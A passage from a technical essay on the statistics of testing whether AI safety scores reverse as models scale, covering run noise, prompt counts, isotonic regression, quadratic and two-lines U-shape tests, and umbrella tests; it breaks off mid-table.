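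A standard deviation describes run noise well when most runs score near the average. For some behaviours, though, the distribution has two peaks: some runs learn the behaviour, others don't, and few score in between. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small models on addition, with 200 seeds at each size, and testing them on longer problems than those in training. At many sizes, accuracy was either high or low. The proportion of successful runs rose gradually with size, but in a series with one run per size, accuracy could jump abruptly if one run was in the low group and the next was in the high group.

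They found the same split in language models. In a test of English grammar with 80 seeds per size, models with three layers clustered around 70 percent accuracy. Most models with six layers reached 100 percent, but some scored 0. Someone who trained one model of each size could have seen a rise of about 30 points or a drop of about 70.

Zhao and colleagues also reset the last layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and retrained them 80 times. At 0.5 billion parameters, some runs scored near zero on a multiple-choice test because they never learned the answer format, while the rest scored at or above the guessing rate. At 1.5 billion, every run scored at or above the guessing rate.

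Suppose a ladder has six model sizes, and the model at each size has an 80 percent chance of scoring 92 and a 20 percent chance of scoring 80, regardless of size. The score then falls by 12 points at the last step 16 percent of the time, and at least one step shows such a fall 65 percent of the time. The fall is about ten times the prompt noise, and testing with more prompts would only confirm it, because the larger model really is less safe than the next smaller one.

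A real reversal can also happen because the probability of a successful training run changes. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell and then recovered as they widened the models, because the proportion of successful runs dipped. The average among successful runs kept rising. A safety score could similarly rise and then fall if larger models landed in the unsafe group more often, even if the safe group kept improving. That would matter to a developer who can afford to train only one large model and cannot choose which group it lands in.

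These tasks measure capability, and it is not known whether safety scores also split into two groups. Sahu and Pandey saw signs of two groups on their hardest task, where about 30 percent of runs landed in the failing group, but the evidence from ten runs was suggestive at best (a p-value of 0.07). If 30 percent of runs do fail, three runs would all miss the failing group about a third of the time. Three similar scores are therefore only weak evidence that there is no failing group, which matters when a developer decides how many times to repeat a run.

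### Prompts needed for rare harms

Prompt noise becomes the main obstacle when the harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how many prompts it takes to tell a harm rate of 1 percent from one of 0.5 percent, or a safety score of 99 from 99.5. With 80 percent power and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the answer is about 3,679 prompts per model. The standard formula gives the same number:

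n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates, 1.645 sets the false alarm rate for a test that looks for a change in only one direction, and 0.842 sets the power. A test for a change in either direction needs 4,670 prompts per model.

For the example ladder's fall from 92 to 89, the formula gives about 1,180 prompts, so 2,000 are enough. For a harm whose rate moves between 0.1 and 0.05 percent, it gives about 37,000. Public test sets are much smaller. Kaur found that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has 23 percent power to detect a halving from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and that the largest of eight sets, with 2,100 prompts, has 59 percent.

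A clean result on a small test set is weak evidence about a trend. If a model produces no harmful responses to 520 prompts, its true harm rate could still be as high as 0.57 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Two models of adjacent sizes could both get this result even if the larger one were several times as likely to cause harm. All of these figures account only for chance variation from the choice of prompts.

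### Judge error and shared prompts

The variance formula also assumes that the judge is right and that the responses are independent. Neither is quite true in practice.

WildGuard labelled 52.8 percent of the responses in the 150-model study as something other than a refusal. After two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they corrected the figure to 27.8 percent. Nearly all the errors were refusals that WildGuard had missed.

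A judge that makes the same errors at every model size shifts or compresses the scores without changing the direction of the trend, but an error rate that changes with size can reverse it. Wrongly flagging one in 30 of model 6's safe responses and none of model 5's would account for the entire 3-point fall in the example. A judge may well treat larger models' responses differently because larger models write differently, as with the Gemma 3 responses that put an ethical disclaimer before the harmful content. Adding prompts doesn't fix this either, because the error repeats on each one.

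Testers normally give every model the same prompts, so the prompt noise in the models' scores is positively correlated. This helps when comparing two models. In the example, model 5 fails on 160 prompts and model 6 on 220. If 120 of those failures are on the same prompts, the standard deviation of the difference drops from 0.93 points to 0.59. Treating the scores as independent therefore gives the wrong estimate of prompt noise. Using the same prompts does not reduce run noise.

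Test sets also often contain many variations on a few templates, and a model that fails on one variation is likely to fail on others. Kaur uses a standard correction that multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 2,000 prompts provide about as much information as 1,050 independent ones. Asking for several responses to each prompt creates the same problem.

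A safety score also depends on where the prompts came from. The 150-model study tested 91 attack templates and checked whether the same one was most effective on both models in a pair. This was true for only 27 percent of pairs from different pretraining runs of the same recipe, and for 67 percent of pairs that differed only in post-training seed. Prompts collected by attacking one model are therefore partly specific to that training run. If a tester finds attacks on the largest model and then runs them on the whole ladder, the largest model may look less safe than its neighbours because the attacks were chosen to break it.

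## Isotonic regression: testing whether the score ever falls

A developer who has an estimate of the noise can test the null hypothesis that the true safety score never falls as model size increases. The most direct way is to find the never-falling curve that best fits the measured scores. If even that curve misses the scores by more than noise would explain, the developer rejects the null hypothesis.

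### Finding the best fit that never falls

Isotonic regression is the statistical name for this best fit. For measured scores y₁ to y₆, it is the set of values μ₁ ≤ μ₂ ≤ … ≤ μ₆ that makes this sum as small as possible:

w₁(y₁ − μ₁)² + w₂(y₂ − μ₂)² + … + w₆(y₆ − μ₆)²

*Isotonic regression for metallic microstructure data* (2020) gives this general form for comparing group averages. A score with a smaller variance gets a larger weight w. Equal weights are reasonable if the tester gives every model the same number of prompts and the run noise is the same at every size.

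The fit depends on the order of the model sizes but not on the distances between them. It is the same whether model 6 is four or forty times the size of model 5, and whether the size axis is linear or logarithmic.

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm is the most commonly used way to compute the fit, according to *Convergence Rates for Bayesian Estimation and Testing in Monotone Regression* (Chakraborty and Ghosal, 2020). Starting from the smallest model, the tester compares each score with the one before it. If the later score is lower, the tester replaces both with their average. The tester then compares that average with the value before it and keeps merging until no value is lower than the one before it.

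In the example ladder, the first five scores (70, 78, 84, 88 and 92) rise. The sixth, 89, is lower than 92, so the two merge into their average, 90.5. That is above 88, so the merging stops.

| Model | Measured score | Fitted score | Squared misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 2 | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| 3 | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| 4 | 88 | 88 | 0 |
| 5 | 92 | 90.5 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 89 | 90.5 | 2.25 |

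The total misfit is 4.5 squared points. A deeper fall would have changed the fit for models further down the ladder. If model 6 had scored 80, its average with model 5 would have been 86, which is below model 4's score, so the fit would have merged all three at 86.7.

### Turning the misfit into a p-value

The test statistic T is the misfit divided by the variance of a single score. If the errors are normally distributed with a known variance, using T is equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under the best never-falling fit and under the best fit with no restriction.

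Suppose for now that prompt noise is the only noise. At a score of 90.5 with 2,000 prompts, the variance is 0.905 × 0.095 / 2,000, or 0.43 squared percentage points. T is then 4.5 / 0.43, or about 10.5.

To judge whether 10.5 is large, the tester needs to know how T varies when the null hypothesis is true. In the case where all six true scores are equal, noise alone determines how many distinct levels the fit has. In 1 of the 720 possible orderings, the measured scores are in rising order, so nothing merges and T is zero. Usually some scores merge, and the more they merge, the larger T tends to be.

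For a fit with a given number of levels, T follows a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The number of variables in the sum, called the degrees of freedom, is here six minus the number of levels. Since the number of levels is itself random, the overall distribution of T is a mixture of these chi-squared distributions, each weighted by the probability of getting its number of levels.

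| Levels in the fit | Weight (out of 720) | Degrees of freedom | Chance that T is 10.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 85 | 2 | 0.53% |
| 3 | 225 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 274 | 4 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 120 | 5 | 6.3% |

The weighted average of the last column is 2.8 percent, so the p-value is about 0.03.

The weights are easy to calculate for any number of sizes if the scores are equally precise. For five sizes, the weights for one to five levels are 24/120, 50/120, 35/120, 10/120 and 1/120. The numerators are Stirling numbers of the first kind. Each numerator for six sizes is five times the five-size numerator for the same number of levels, plus the five-size numerator for one level fewer. For two levels, it is 5 × 50 + 24 = 274. According to *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (2017), Bartholomew worked out the weights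 for up to five groups in 1959 and conjectured the general rule, which Miles then proved.

The weights change if the models have different numbers of prompts or different amounts of run noise. *Wald type and Phi-divergence based test-statistics for isotonic binomial proportions* (2014) covers order-restricted tests on proportions, such as safety scores. The large-sample distribution for these tests is also a mixture of chi-squared distributions, and a tester can estimate the weights by simulation.

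### Why a flat ladder is the hardest case

The calculation assumed equal true scores, but the null hypothesis also includes every ladder whose true scores rise. The p-value is still valid for those ladders because a rise can only make T smaller.

We can show this by first finding the best never-falling fit to the six noise errors alone. Adding the true scores, which also never fall, gives a never-falling curve that misses the measured scores by exactly as much as the first fit missed the noise. The best fit to the measured scores is at least as close, so its misfit is no larger than the misfit for a flat ladder with the same noise.

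A flat ladder is also the only case in which the tester can calculate the distribution. *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* points out that in any other case the distribution depends on the unknown true scores.

This protection makes the test very conservative on ladders that climb. For six sizes, T has to reach about 9.1 to give a p-value of 0.05. If the true scores climb steeply up to model 5 and models 5 and 6 are equally safe, T exceeds 9.1 only about 0.13 percent of the time, although the nominal false alarm rate is 5 percent. The example ladder looks much more like this than like a flat one, so the test loses a lot of power by guarding against a flat ladder, which the first four steps already make implausible.

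### The result depends on the run noise

The p-value of 0.03 accounts only for prompt noise, so it applies to these six particular models. To test the effect of size, the tester must add the run noise to the variance. With run noise of 2 points, the variance is 0.43 + 4 = 4.43, T drops to about 1.0, and the p-value rises to about 0.8.

The table shows this for several levels of run noise, with two other tests for comparison. The 3.4-point figure is the one measured on small safety-trained models.

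| Run noise (standard deviation, points) | T | p, mixture test | p, test given the number of levels | p, last step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The mixture test's p-value rises above 0.05 once run noise reaches just over a quarter of a point. Run noise of 1 to 3.4 points seems plausible for safety scores, so this test gives almost no evidence that the trend in the example ladder has turned.

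Testing all the models on the same prompts makes little difference once run noise is included. If the overlap in failures cuts the standard deviation of each difference between two scores from 0.93 to 0.59 points, T rises from 10.5 to about 26 with prompt noise alone. With run noise of 2 points added, the p-value only falls from 0.83 to 0.82.

With one model per size, the tester can't estimate the run noise from the scores alone. They have to measure it with repeated training runs or assume a value, and an assumed value largely determines the test result.

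On harmful prompts, the four Gemma 3 models that Deniz and colleagues tested had safety scores of 93.8, 91.4, 84.4 and 85.5, from smallest to largest. Isotonic regression merges all four into one level at 88.8, with a misfit of 62 squared points. For four sizes, the weights for one, two, three and four levels are 6, 11, 6 and 1 out of 24. If run noise is 2 points, T is 13.6 and the p-value is about 0.001. If it is 3.4 points, T is 5.1 and the p-value is about 0.08. The evidence that safety falls somewhere in this family is therefore fairly strong, unless run noise is near the top of the plausible range. It is not evidence of a reversal, because no rise came before the fall.

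### The price of looking for a fall anywhere

With prompt noise only, a one-sided test of the last step (one that looks only for a fall) gives a p-value of about 0.0006, nearly fifty times smaller than the mixture test's 0.03. Both tests use the same evidence, because when only two scores merge, T is the square of the number of standard deviations between them, here 3.2 squared. The mixture test gives a larger p-value because it allows for a fall at any step, not just the last.

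The smaller p-value is correct only if the developer decided before seeing the scores to test just the last step. That can be sensible, because the last step matters most for the decision to scale. A developer who would have reacted to a fall at any step has to correct for having had five chances to find one. The simplest correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of steps, which gives 5 × 0.0006 = 0.003.

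The mixture test loses more power than that because it also tests for falls spread over several steps. Suppose six models scored 92, 91, 90, 89, 88 and 87. With prompt noise alone, each step is about one standard deviation, and a one-sided test of any single step gives a p-value of about 0.15. Isotonic regression merges all six at 89.5, T is about 37, and the p-value is below one in a million. This doesn't help detect a single drop at the end of a steep climb. With prompt noise only, the last step of the example ladder has to fall by about 2.8 points before the mixture test detects it at the 5 percent level, compared with 1.5 points for a test of that step alone.

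*Adaptive Critical Value for Constrained Likelihood Ratio Testing* (2018) describes a way to recover some of the lost power. The tester counts the levels in the fit and compares T with the chi-squared distribution for that count, instead of averaging over the distributions for all possible counts. The fit to the example ladder has five levels, which leaves one degree of freedom, so T only has to reach 3.84 instead of 9.1. The p-value with prompt noise is then about 0.001.

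If all six scores merge, this version has a threshold of 11.1, which makes it stricter than the mixture test. It suits a developer who expects a long climb and perhaps one fall, which is how a reversal would first appear. Run noise of about 0.9 points would still make the example's result non-significant. The developer has to choose between the versions in advance, because running both and reporting the smaller p-value would raise the false alarm rate.

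### Tests designed for many points

Most research on testing whether a curve is monotone deals with a different situation, where there is one noisy measurement at each of many closely spaced points. These tests assume no particular formula for the curve, which makes them attractive for safety scores, but they rely on neighbouring points in place of repeated measurements.

Baraud, Huet and Laurent (2005), in *Testing convex hypotheses on the mean of a Gaussian vector*, compare averages of blocks of neighbouring points. If the curve never falls, a later block should not have a lower true average than an earlier one. They compare every pair of blocks, at several block sizes, and reject the hypothesis that the curve never falls if any fall exceeds a threshold found by simulating a flat curve. They estimate the noise from the scatter of the points within the smallest blocks.

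With normal errors, the false alarm rate is exact for any number of points, and a flat curve is again the hardest case. The guarantee on power holds only when the number of points is "large enough". The simulations used 100 points in up to 15 or 25 blocks. With 25 blocks and occasional very large errors, the false alarm rate rose from about 5 percent to 9.3 percent. That could matter for safety scores if a few training runs are much worse than the rest.

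With only six scores, grouping them in blocks of two can hide a fall. The example ladder splits into (70, 78), (84, 88) and (92, 89), with averages of 74, 86 and 90.5. These averages rise throughout, so the test can't reject the hypothesis that the score never falls. The method treats the fall from 92 to 89 as noise because both scores are in the same block. It also treats the 8-point climb from model 1 to model 2 as noise, and the estimated standard deviation is 3.9 points, about six times the actual prompt noise.

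*Testing monotonicity via local least concave majorants* (Akakpo, Balabdaoui and Durot, 2014) uses running sums instead. If scores never fall, each new score adds at least as much to the running total as the one before, so a plot of the total bends upwards or stays straight. For every possible interval, the test measures how far the plot departs from the closest such curve lying below it, then takes the largest scaled distance. The paper presents the mirror image, a test that a curve never rises. Again, the false alarm rate is exact and a flat curve is the hardest case.

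Akakpo and colleagues also group the points in pairs when they don't know the size of the noise. They use the differences within pairs to estimate the noise and run the test on the pair averages, so the example ladder would again become 74, 86 and 90.5. Their guarantee on power then requires at least 18 ln(2/α) points, where α is the false alarm rate. At a rate of 5 percent, that is 67 points.

In their simulations, power declined quickly with fewer points. On seven curves that broke the rule, it ranged from 0.68 to 1.00 with 100 points and from 0.34 to 0.90 with 50. For a shallow dip in an otherwise steady trend, power with 50 points was at most 0.01, lower than the nominal false alarm rate. Like the isotonic test, this test is conservative when the trend climbs steeply.

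Komarova and Hidalgo (2020), in *Testing Nonparametric Shape Restrictions*, fit a smooth, never-falling curve made of polynomial pieces, then add up the residuals (the gaps between the data and the curve) from left to right. If the true trend does fall, the residuals are mostly positive or mostly negative for a stretch, and their running total moves too far from zero. Fitting the curve distorts this total, so they apply a correction that makes its behaviour predictable in large samples.

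This test needs far more data than a size ladder provides. The number of polynomial pieces has to grow with the number of points. The statistic uses n − L − 2 running totals, where n is the number of points and L is the number of coefficients in the curve. A single cubic has four coefficients, so with six models no running totals remain. Komarova and Hidalgo also found that the large-sample thresholds were inaccurate in realistic samples, and recommend resampling the data to find better ones.

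### Bayesian tests

A Bayesian test starts with a prior, the probabilities assigned to the possible curves before seeing the data. *Nonparametric Bayesian testing for monotonicity* (Scott, Shively and Walker, 2014) uses a Bayes factor, the probability of the data if the curve is monotone divided by their probability if it is not. One of its three tests models the slope as a random path and estimates where the slope first drops below zero. The other two build the curve from quadratic pieces and check the sign of the slope at each join.

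They compared their tests with earlier ones on 11 curves, using 100 points per data set and 100 data sets per curve. To make the comparison fair, they set each threshold so that the test rejected 5 percent of 1,000 simulated flat data sets. The table gives the percentage of data sets that each test classified correctly.

| Test | Flat line | Falling line | Rising line with a shallow dip | Average of all 11 curves |
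|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott and colleagues, random slope | 98 | 72 | 92 | 85.9 |
| Scott and colleagues, quadratic pieces, first prior | 95 | 74 | 91 | 87.2 |
| Scott and colleagues, quadratic pieces, second prior | 95 | 63 | 47 | 84.7 |
| Baraud and colleagues | 97 | 64 | 1 | 62.3 |
| Akakpo and colleagues | 94 | 33 | 4 | 59.5 |

The dip is the most relevant case for a ladder that climbs and then drops slightly. Two of the Bayesian versions detected it over 90 percent of the time, the third about half the time, and the two older tests almost never. The third version has the same quadratic pieces as one of the other two and differs only in its prior, so the prior made a large difference even with 100 points.

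With six points the prior would matter much more. Scott and colleagues warn that the Bayes factor depends heavily on how widely the prior spreads its probability over possible curves, and their quadratic version allows for 33 joins, while the example ladder has six scores. Their proof that the test eventually gives the right answer applies as the number of points grows without limit. The guarantee for a later Bayesian test by Chakraborty and Ghosal applies in the same limit. That test draws possible curves from the updated probabilities and measures how far each one lies from its own isotonic regression.

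A developer might want to use the Bayesian approach because the updated probabilities also give the probability of a fall between any two chosen sizes, without a separate correction for each question. That probability still depends on the prior and on the assumed run noise. In one illustration by Scott and colleagues, the true curve was a rising straight line, but their test gave a 74 percent probability that it fell somewhere. The tests of Baraud and colleagues and of Akakpo and colleagues wrongly rejected monotonicity on the same data.

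## U-shape tests and rank tests: asking for a rise and then a fall

Isotonic regression can show that a safety score falls somewhere, but a reversal is a rise followed by a fall. Economists and psychologists look for U-shaped and upside-down-U curves with tests that require both a rise and a fall. Toxicologists have their own tests for chemicals whose effect grows with the dose until the dose becomes poisonous. Both kinds of test have faults that matter a great deal with only six models.

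### Fitting a quadratic curve

The usual method is to fit a quadratic curve:

score = a + bx + cx²

Here x is a model's position in the ladder, from 1 to 6, and each step is a fourfold increase in size. A negative c means the curve bends downwards, and researchers often report an inverted U when c is significantly below zero.

For the example ladder, the best-fitting curve is 58.9 + 11.9x − 1.125x². The squared term is 5.8 standard errors from zero (p = 0.01), where a standard error is the estimated standard deviation of a fitted number. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because a curve that climbs steeply and then levels off also gives a negative squared term. The climb already slows over the first five scores, which rise by 8, 6, 4 and 4 points.

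Many researchers also check that the peak of the fitted curve lies within the range of the data. In the example it does, at x = 5.3, just past model 5. Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, call this check sensible but insufficient, because the estimated peak is uncertain, and if it is near the end of the range, the true peak may lie outside it.

### Lind and Mehlum's test of two slopes

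Their own test uses the slope of the fitted curve, b + 2cx, at each end of the range. To report an inverted U, the tester must find a slope significantly above zero at the smallest x and significantly below zero at the largest. Each check is an ordinary one-sided t-test, and the overall p-value is the larger of the two. The tester doesn't need to correct for running two tests. If there is no inverted U, at least one slope lacks the required sign, and the test for that slope gives a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time.

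| End of the example ladder | Fitted slope (points per step) | Standard error | t (slope divided by standard error) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +9.65 | 1.01 | 9.5 | 0.001 |
| Model 6 | −1.60 | 1.01 | −1.6 | 0.11 |

The rise is clear but the fall isn't significant, so the test does not detect a reversal. Fitting three coefficients to six scores leaves three degrees of freedom, so the slope at model 6 would have to be 2.35 standard errors below zero to reach a p-value of 0.05, compared with 1.645 in a large sample. Four models would leave one degree of freedom and raise the threshold to 6.3. The test can't be run with three models, because a quadratic passes exactly through any three scores.

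Lind and Mehlum show that the same test can be run by calculating a confidence interval for the peak, using Fieller's method for the ratio of two estimates. The test is significant at the 5 percent level if the 90 percent interval lies entirely within the range of the data. In the example, the interval runs from x = 4.7 to x = 6.6, so the data are compatible with a peak just before model 5 and with one at a size larger than any the developer has trained.

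Their worked example shows that the evidence can be much weaker under this test, even with plenty of data. It tests the Kuznets curve, the idea that inequality rises and then falls as countries get richer, on 232 observations from 29 countries. The squared term is 2.9 standard errors from zero, but the slope at the richest end is only 1.85 standard errors below zero, with a p-value of 0.03. They also looked at seven articles in the *American Economic Review* that had used regression to identify a U or an inverted U, and found that none had used this test. They still thought most published claims of a U shape were fairly safe.

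A developer can use this test without a separate estimate of run noise, which the isotonic test required. The test estimates the noise from the scatter of the scores around the curve, which includes both prompt noise and run noise. In the example, the scatter has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but with three degrees of freedom the 95 percent interval is 0.7 to 4.4 points. If the developer instead assumes a run noise of 2 points, the p-value for the fall rises from 0.11 to 0.19.

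The estimate also depends on the true curve being quadratic, because any other shape adds to the scatter. The test would report a reversal at the 5 percent level only if model 6 scored between 50 and 81, where 81 is a fall of 11 points from model 5. Below 50, a quadratic fits so sudden a drop so badly that the estimated noise becomes too large for the test to detect even the rise from model 1.

### Curves that only level off

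The test can also report a reversal when the score never falls. In *Two-lines*, Simonsohn (2017) compared methods on simulated data and found that quadratic regression could have a false alarm rate of 100 percent, for instance by classifying a logarithm, which flattens but never turns, as U-shaped. These simulations used Lind and Mehlum's stricter version of the quadratic test, which Simonsohn considers valid only if the true relationship is quadratic.

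A safety score that grew with the logarithm of model size would be a straight line on the axis used here and would cause no trouble. But scores can flatten even on a logarithmic axis as they approach 100. The second and third ladders below are invented scores that rise at every step and contain no noise.

| Scores, smallest model to largest | p, squared term | Fitted slope at model 6 | p, Lind and Mehlum's test |
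|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 78, 84, 88, 92, 89 (example ladder) | 0.01 | −1.6 | 0.11 |
| 66, 78, 86, 90, 91, 92 | 0.003 | −2.5 | 0.03 |
| 72, 78, 86, 90, 91, 92 | 0.01 | −0.6 | 0.26 |

The test reports a reversal in the second ladder, which has none, and misses the drop in the example ladder. The second and third ladders differ only in the smallest model's score. Lowering that score from 72 to 66 produces a significant "fall" among models more than a thousand times larger.

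*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) explains why this happens, using a study of creativity at work. The study fit a quadratic to data from 188 pairs of employees and supervisors, and reported that employees were most creative when they used AI moderately. About 38 percent of the employees rated their use of AI between 1 and 2 on a 7-point scale, and fewer than 10 percent rated it above 6. Creativity rose steeply at the low end and then flattened. A quadratic can follow a steep rise that flattens, but it can't stay flat, so it has to turn down at higher levels of use. When Simonsohn removed the employees with the lowest use, the downturn at high use disappeared, even though every high-use employee was still in the data.

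The arithmetic for six evenly spaced models is just as strange. If y₁ to y₆ are the scores, the fitted slope at model 6 is

0.30y₁ − 0.18y₂ − 0.39y₃ − 0.33y₄ − 0.004y₅ + 0.59y₆

Model 5 has almost no weight in the slope that this test examines. A developer looking at the example ladder is worried because 89 is lower than 92, but the slope would hardly change if model 5 had scored 82. The smallest model has about 85 times as much influence on the slope as model 5 does.

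Kostyshak (2017) notes in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships* that a quadratic fit is usually good where there are many observations but can be badly wrong where there are few. In one of his simulations, 95 percent of the observations had x below about 60, and the fitted curve turned up beyond that point although the true curve kept falling. A developer who trains many small models and a few large ones would have the same problem, because the fit would be least reliable at the large sizes, which matter most.

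Converting the scores to the log-odds of a safe response helps with flattening near 100, because log-odds have no ceiling. Lind and Mehlum note that their test extends to models of this type when samples are large. Refitting the quadratic to the log-odds raises the second ladder's p-value from 0.03 to 0.39, which removes the false alarm, but it also raises the example ladder's p-value from 0.11 to 0.42. The result therefore depends on the choice of scale, and six scores are too few to show which scale is right. Isotonic regression is less sensitive to this choice, because changing the scale doesn't change which scores are out of order.

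A quadratic can still lead to the right conclusion. *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025) revisits a well-known claim, originally based on a quadratic, that industries innovate most at intermediate levels of competition. The reanalysis replaced the quadratic with a hinge, two straight lines joined by a smooth bend, which can level off or turn down depending on the data. All 4,000 simulated draws from the fitted model sloped downward on the right-hand side, so the inverted U in the data held up. Even with 354 records from 17 industries, the position of the bend was hard to estimate.

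### The two-lines test

Simonsohn proposed fitting two straight lines, one to the low values of x and one to the high values. The result counts as an inverted U if the first line slopes up, the second slopes down, and both slopes are significant at the 5 percent level. The data don't have to follow a straight line on either side, because each fitted line still estimates the average slope over its range. The test also doesn't force the lines to meet, because then the data on one side would affect the slope on the other, and the false alarm rate could be very high. This is a problem for change-point methods, which often make the lines meet.

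The difficult part is choosing the break between low and high values. An earlier post on the blog Data Colada proposed two lines as a simple alternative to the quadratic, split at the quadratic's highest point. Simonsohn later found that this split was the worst of the rules he compared. Fitting three lines, with a flat one in the middle, was the next worst.

His preferred rule is called Robin Hood because it takes data from the stronger line and gives it to the weaker one. The code for *Two-Lines Test of U-Shapes*, which Simonsohn last updated in December 2025, does this in four steps:

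1. Fit a flexible smooth curve and find its highest point, ignoring the lowest and highest tenth of the x values.
2. Find the flat region around the peak, meaning every x where the curve plus one standard error is above that highest point.
3. Split the data at the middle of the flat region, fit the two lines, and calculate how many standard errors each slope is from zero. Call these numbers z₁ and z₂, ignoring their signs.
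4. Move the break to the point that has a fraction z₂/(z₁ + z₂) of the flat region's observations below it, and fit the lines again.

If the rising line's slope is 6 standard errors from zero and the falling line's slope is 2, the fraction is 0.25. The break moves to the left, so the falling line gets more data.

Soon after the test came out, Yair Heller found a case in which its false alarm rate was about 20 percent. The true curve rose and then went flat, and the flat part was noisier than the rising part. The original test assumed equal noise everywhere, so it underestimated the error of the second slope. Simonsohn fixed this with robust standard errors, which allow the noise to vary along the curve. Safety scores need this correction too, since prompt noise depends on the score and run noise may change with model size.

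The evidence that the test works comes mostly from simulations. In a comment on *Post-publication review succeeds again!* (2017), a blog post about Heller's discovery, Dean Eckles pointed out that Simonsohn's paper had no mathematical proof, or even a sketch of one. The paper compared the test with alternatives across many simulated scenarios, but these did not include Heller's case.

Kostyshak raises a different objection in the comments on *Timeline for What is a strict definition of U-shaped relationship?*. The two-lines test concerns average slopes, so a curve can change direction more than once and still pass. He believes the test would classify one of his own test curves, which has three turning points, as a U, but he had not checked.

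For a developer, this objection matters most among the largest models. Suppose the three largest score 92, 84 and 86. A line fitted to these scores falls by 3 points per step, but the last step rises by 2 points, so the average slope doesn't show whether safety is still declining. A small dip among the smaller models matters less, and it may be an advantage if a test ignores it.

Kostyshak's own test is stricter about shape. It smooths the data over wider and wider windows until the curve has at most one turning point. If that takes a very wide window, the test rejects the null hypothesis that the curve is U-shaped or monotone, which is evidence of extra turns. Because the null hypothesis includes both shapes, the tester would still have to reject monotonicity separately to detect a reversal.

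### Why an upper line needs more than two models

In the example ladder, the only sensible break is at model 5. Simonsohn's code includes the model at the break in both lines, so the upper line is fitted to models 5 and 6 and has a slope of −3. A straight line fits any two points exactly, which leaves no scatter for estimating how far off the slope might be.

Robust standard errors make this worse. The code first tries HC3, which divides each model's residual by a number that reaches zero when the line has to pass through that model's score. For models 5 and 6, that is zero divided by zero. If HC3 returns no value, the code switches to the older HC1, which uses the residuals without that division. Both residuals are zero, so the standard error would also be zero, apart from rounding error. A fall of either 3 points or 0.1 points would then look overwhelmingly significant.

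HC1 is a poor choice for a ladder in any case. A Data Colada post cites Long and Ervin's advice to use HC3 for samples of fewer than 250 observations.

The tester could estimate the noise from the lower line by assuming that it is the same at every size. A line through models 1 to 4 has residuals of −1, +1, +1 and −1 points, which give the upper line's slope a standard error of 2 points. The fall is then 1.5 standard errors, and with two degrees of freedom the two-sided p-value is 0.27. But the residuals show a curve, with the middle scores above the line and the outer ones below it, so the estimate mostly measures how the climb slows down rather than noise.

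Moving the break down to model 4 gives the upper line a third point, but the line then rises, because the scores 88, 92 and 89 have an average slope of +0.5 points per step. Three models would generally show a fall only if safety declined for two steps in a row. By then the developer would have trained two models beyond the peak, and the test was meant to avoid the expense of training even one.

Kostyshak describes a similar problem with comparing each level to the one before it. Near a turning point the true curve is almost flat, so neighbouring levels differ very little and the test needs a large sample to tell them apart. A developer watching for the start of a reversal is looking at that part of the curve.

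### Downturns at high doses

Toxicologists often test a handful of doses, each several times the last, and the response can fall at the highest doses. One example is the Ames test, which checks whether a chemical causes mutations. A technician takes bacteria that can't grow without a particular nutrient, exposes them to the chemical, and counts the colonies that appear because a mutation has removed this need. Higher doses usually cause more mutations. *Nonparametric Procedures for Comparing Umbrella Pattern Treatment Effects with a Control* (Chen and Wolfe, 1993) explains that high doses can also poison the bacteria, which leaves fewer of them to mutate, so the count falls.

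The table gives results for a dye, Acid Red 114, from the documentation of a statistical function, *mackWolfeTest*.

| Dose (micrograms per millilitre) | Colonies on three plates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22, 23, 35 | 26.7 |
| 100 | 60, 59, 54 | 57.7 |
| 333 | 98, 78, 50 | 75.3 |
| 1,000 | 60, 82, 59 | 67.0 |
| 3,333 | 22, 44, 33 | 33.0 |
| 10,000 | 23, 21, 25 | 23.0 |

Statisticians call this rise and fall an umbrella pattern. The tests for it use only the order of the observations, so they don't assume a quadratic or any other formula. Changing the scale of the score doesn't affect the result.

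### The Mack-Wolfe test

Mack and Wolfe published the best-known umbrella test in 1981. If the tester knows the peak in advance, the test statistic is

A = (pairs in rising order up to the peak) + (pairs in falling order from the peak onward)

Each pair consists of two observations from different doses on the same side of the peak, and the peak dose belongs to both sides. With the peak set at 333, the dye data contain 81 such pairs, and 72 are in the expected order. If dose had no effect, an average of 40.5 pairs would be in that order, with a standard deviation of about 9.8. The observed 72 is 3.2 standard deviations above that average, which gives a p-value of about 0.0007.

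If the peak is unknown, the test first estimates it as the dose whose observations most often exceed those at other doses. In the dye data, the doses 333 and 1,000 tie, each exceeding the other doses in 38 of 45 comparisons, with equal counts scored as a half. Even with three plates per dose, the peak is uncertain by a factor of three. Chen and Wolfe report Mack and Wolfe's advice to average the statistic over the tied doses. Because the test chooses the peak from the data, the normal distribution no longer gives the right p-value. *mackWolfeTest* instead shuffles the observations among the doses, 1,000 times by default, to find how often chance gives a statistic at least as large.

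The null hypothesis is that every dose has the same effect. Safety scores that rise all the way can also lead to rejecting it, so the test is unsuitable for detecting a reversal. The table compares the example ladder with the version in which model 6 scores 95. The p-values are exact and come from the possible orderings of six scores.

| Scores | Peak set in advance at model 5 | Peak estimated from the scores |
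|---|---|---|
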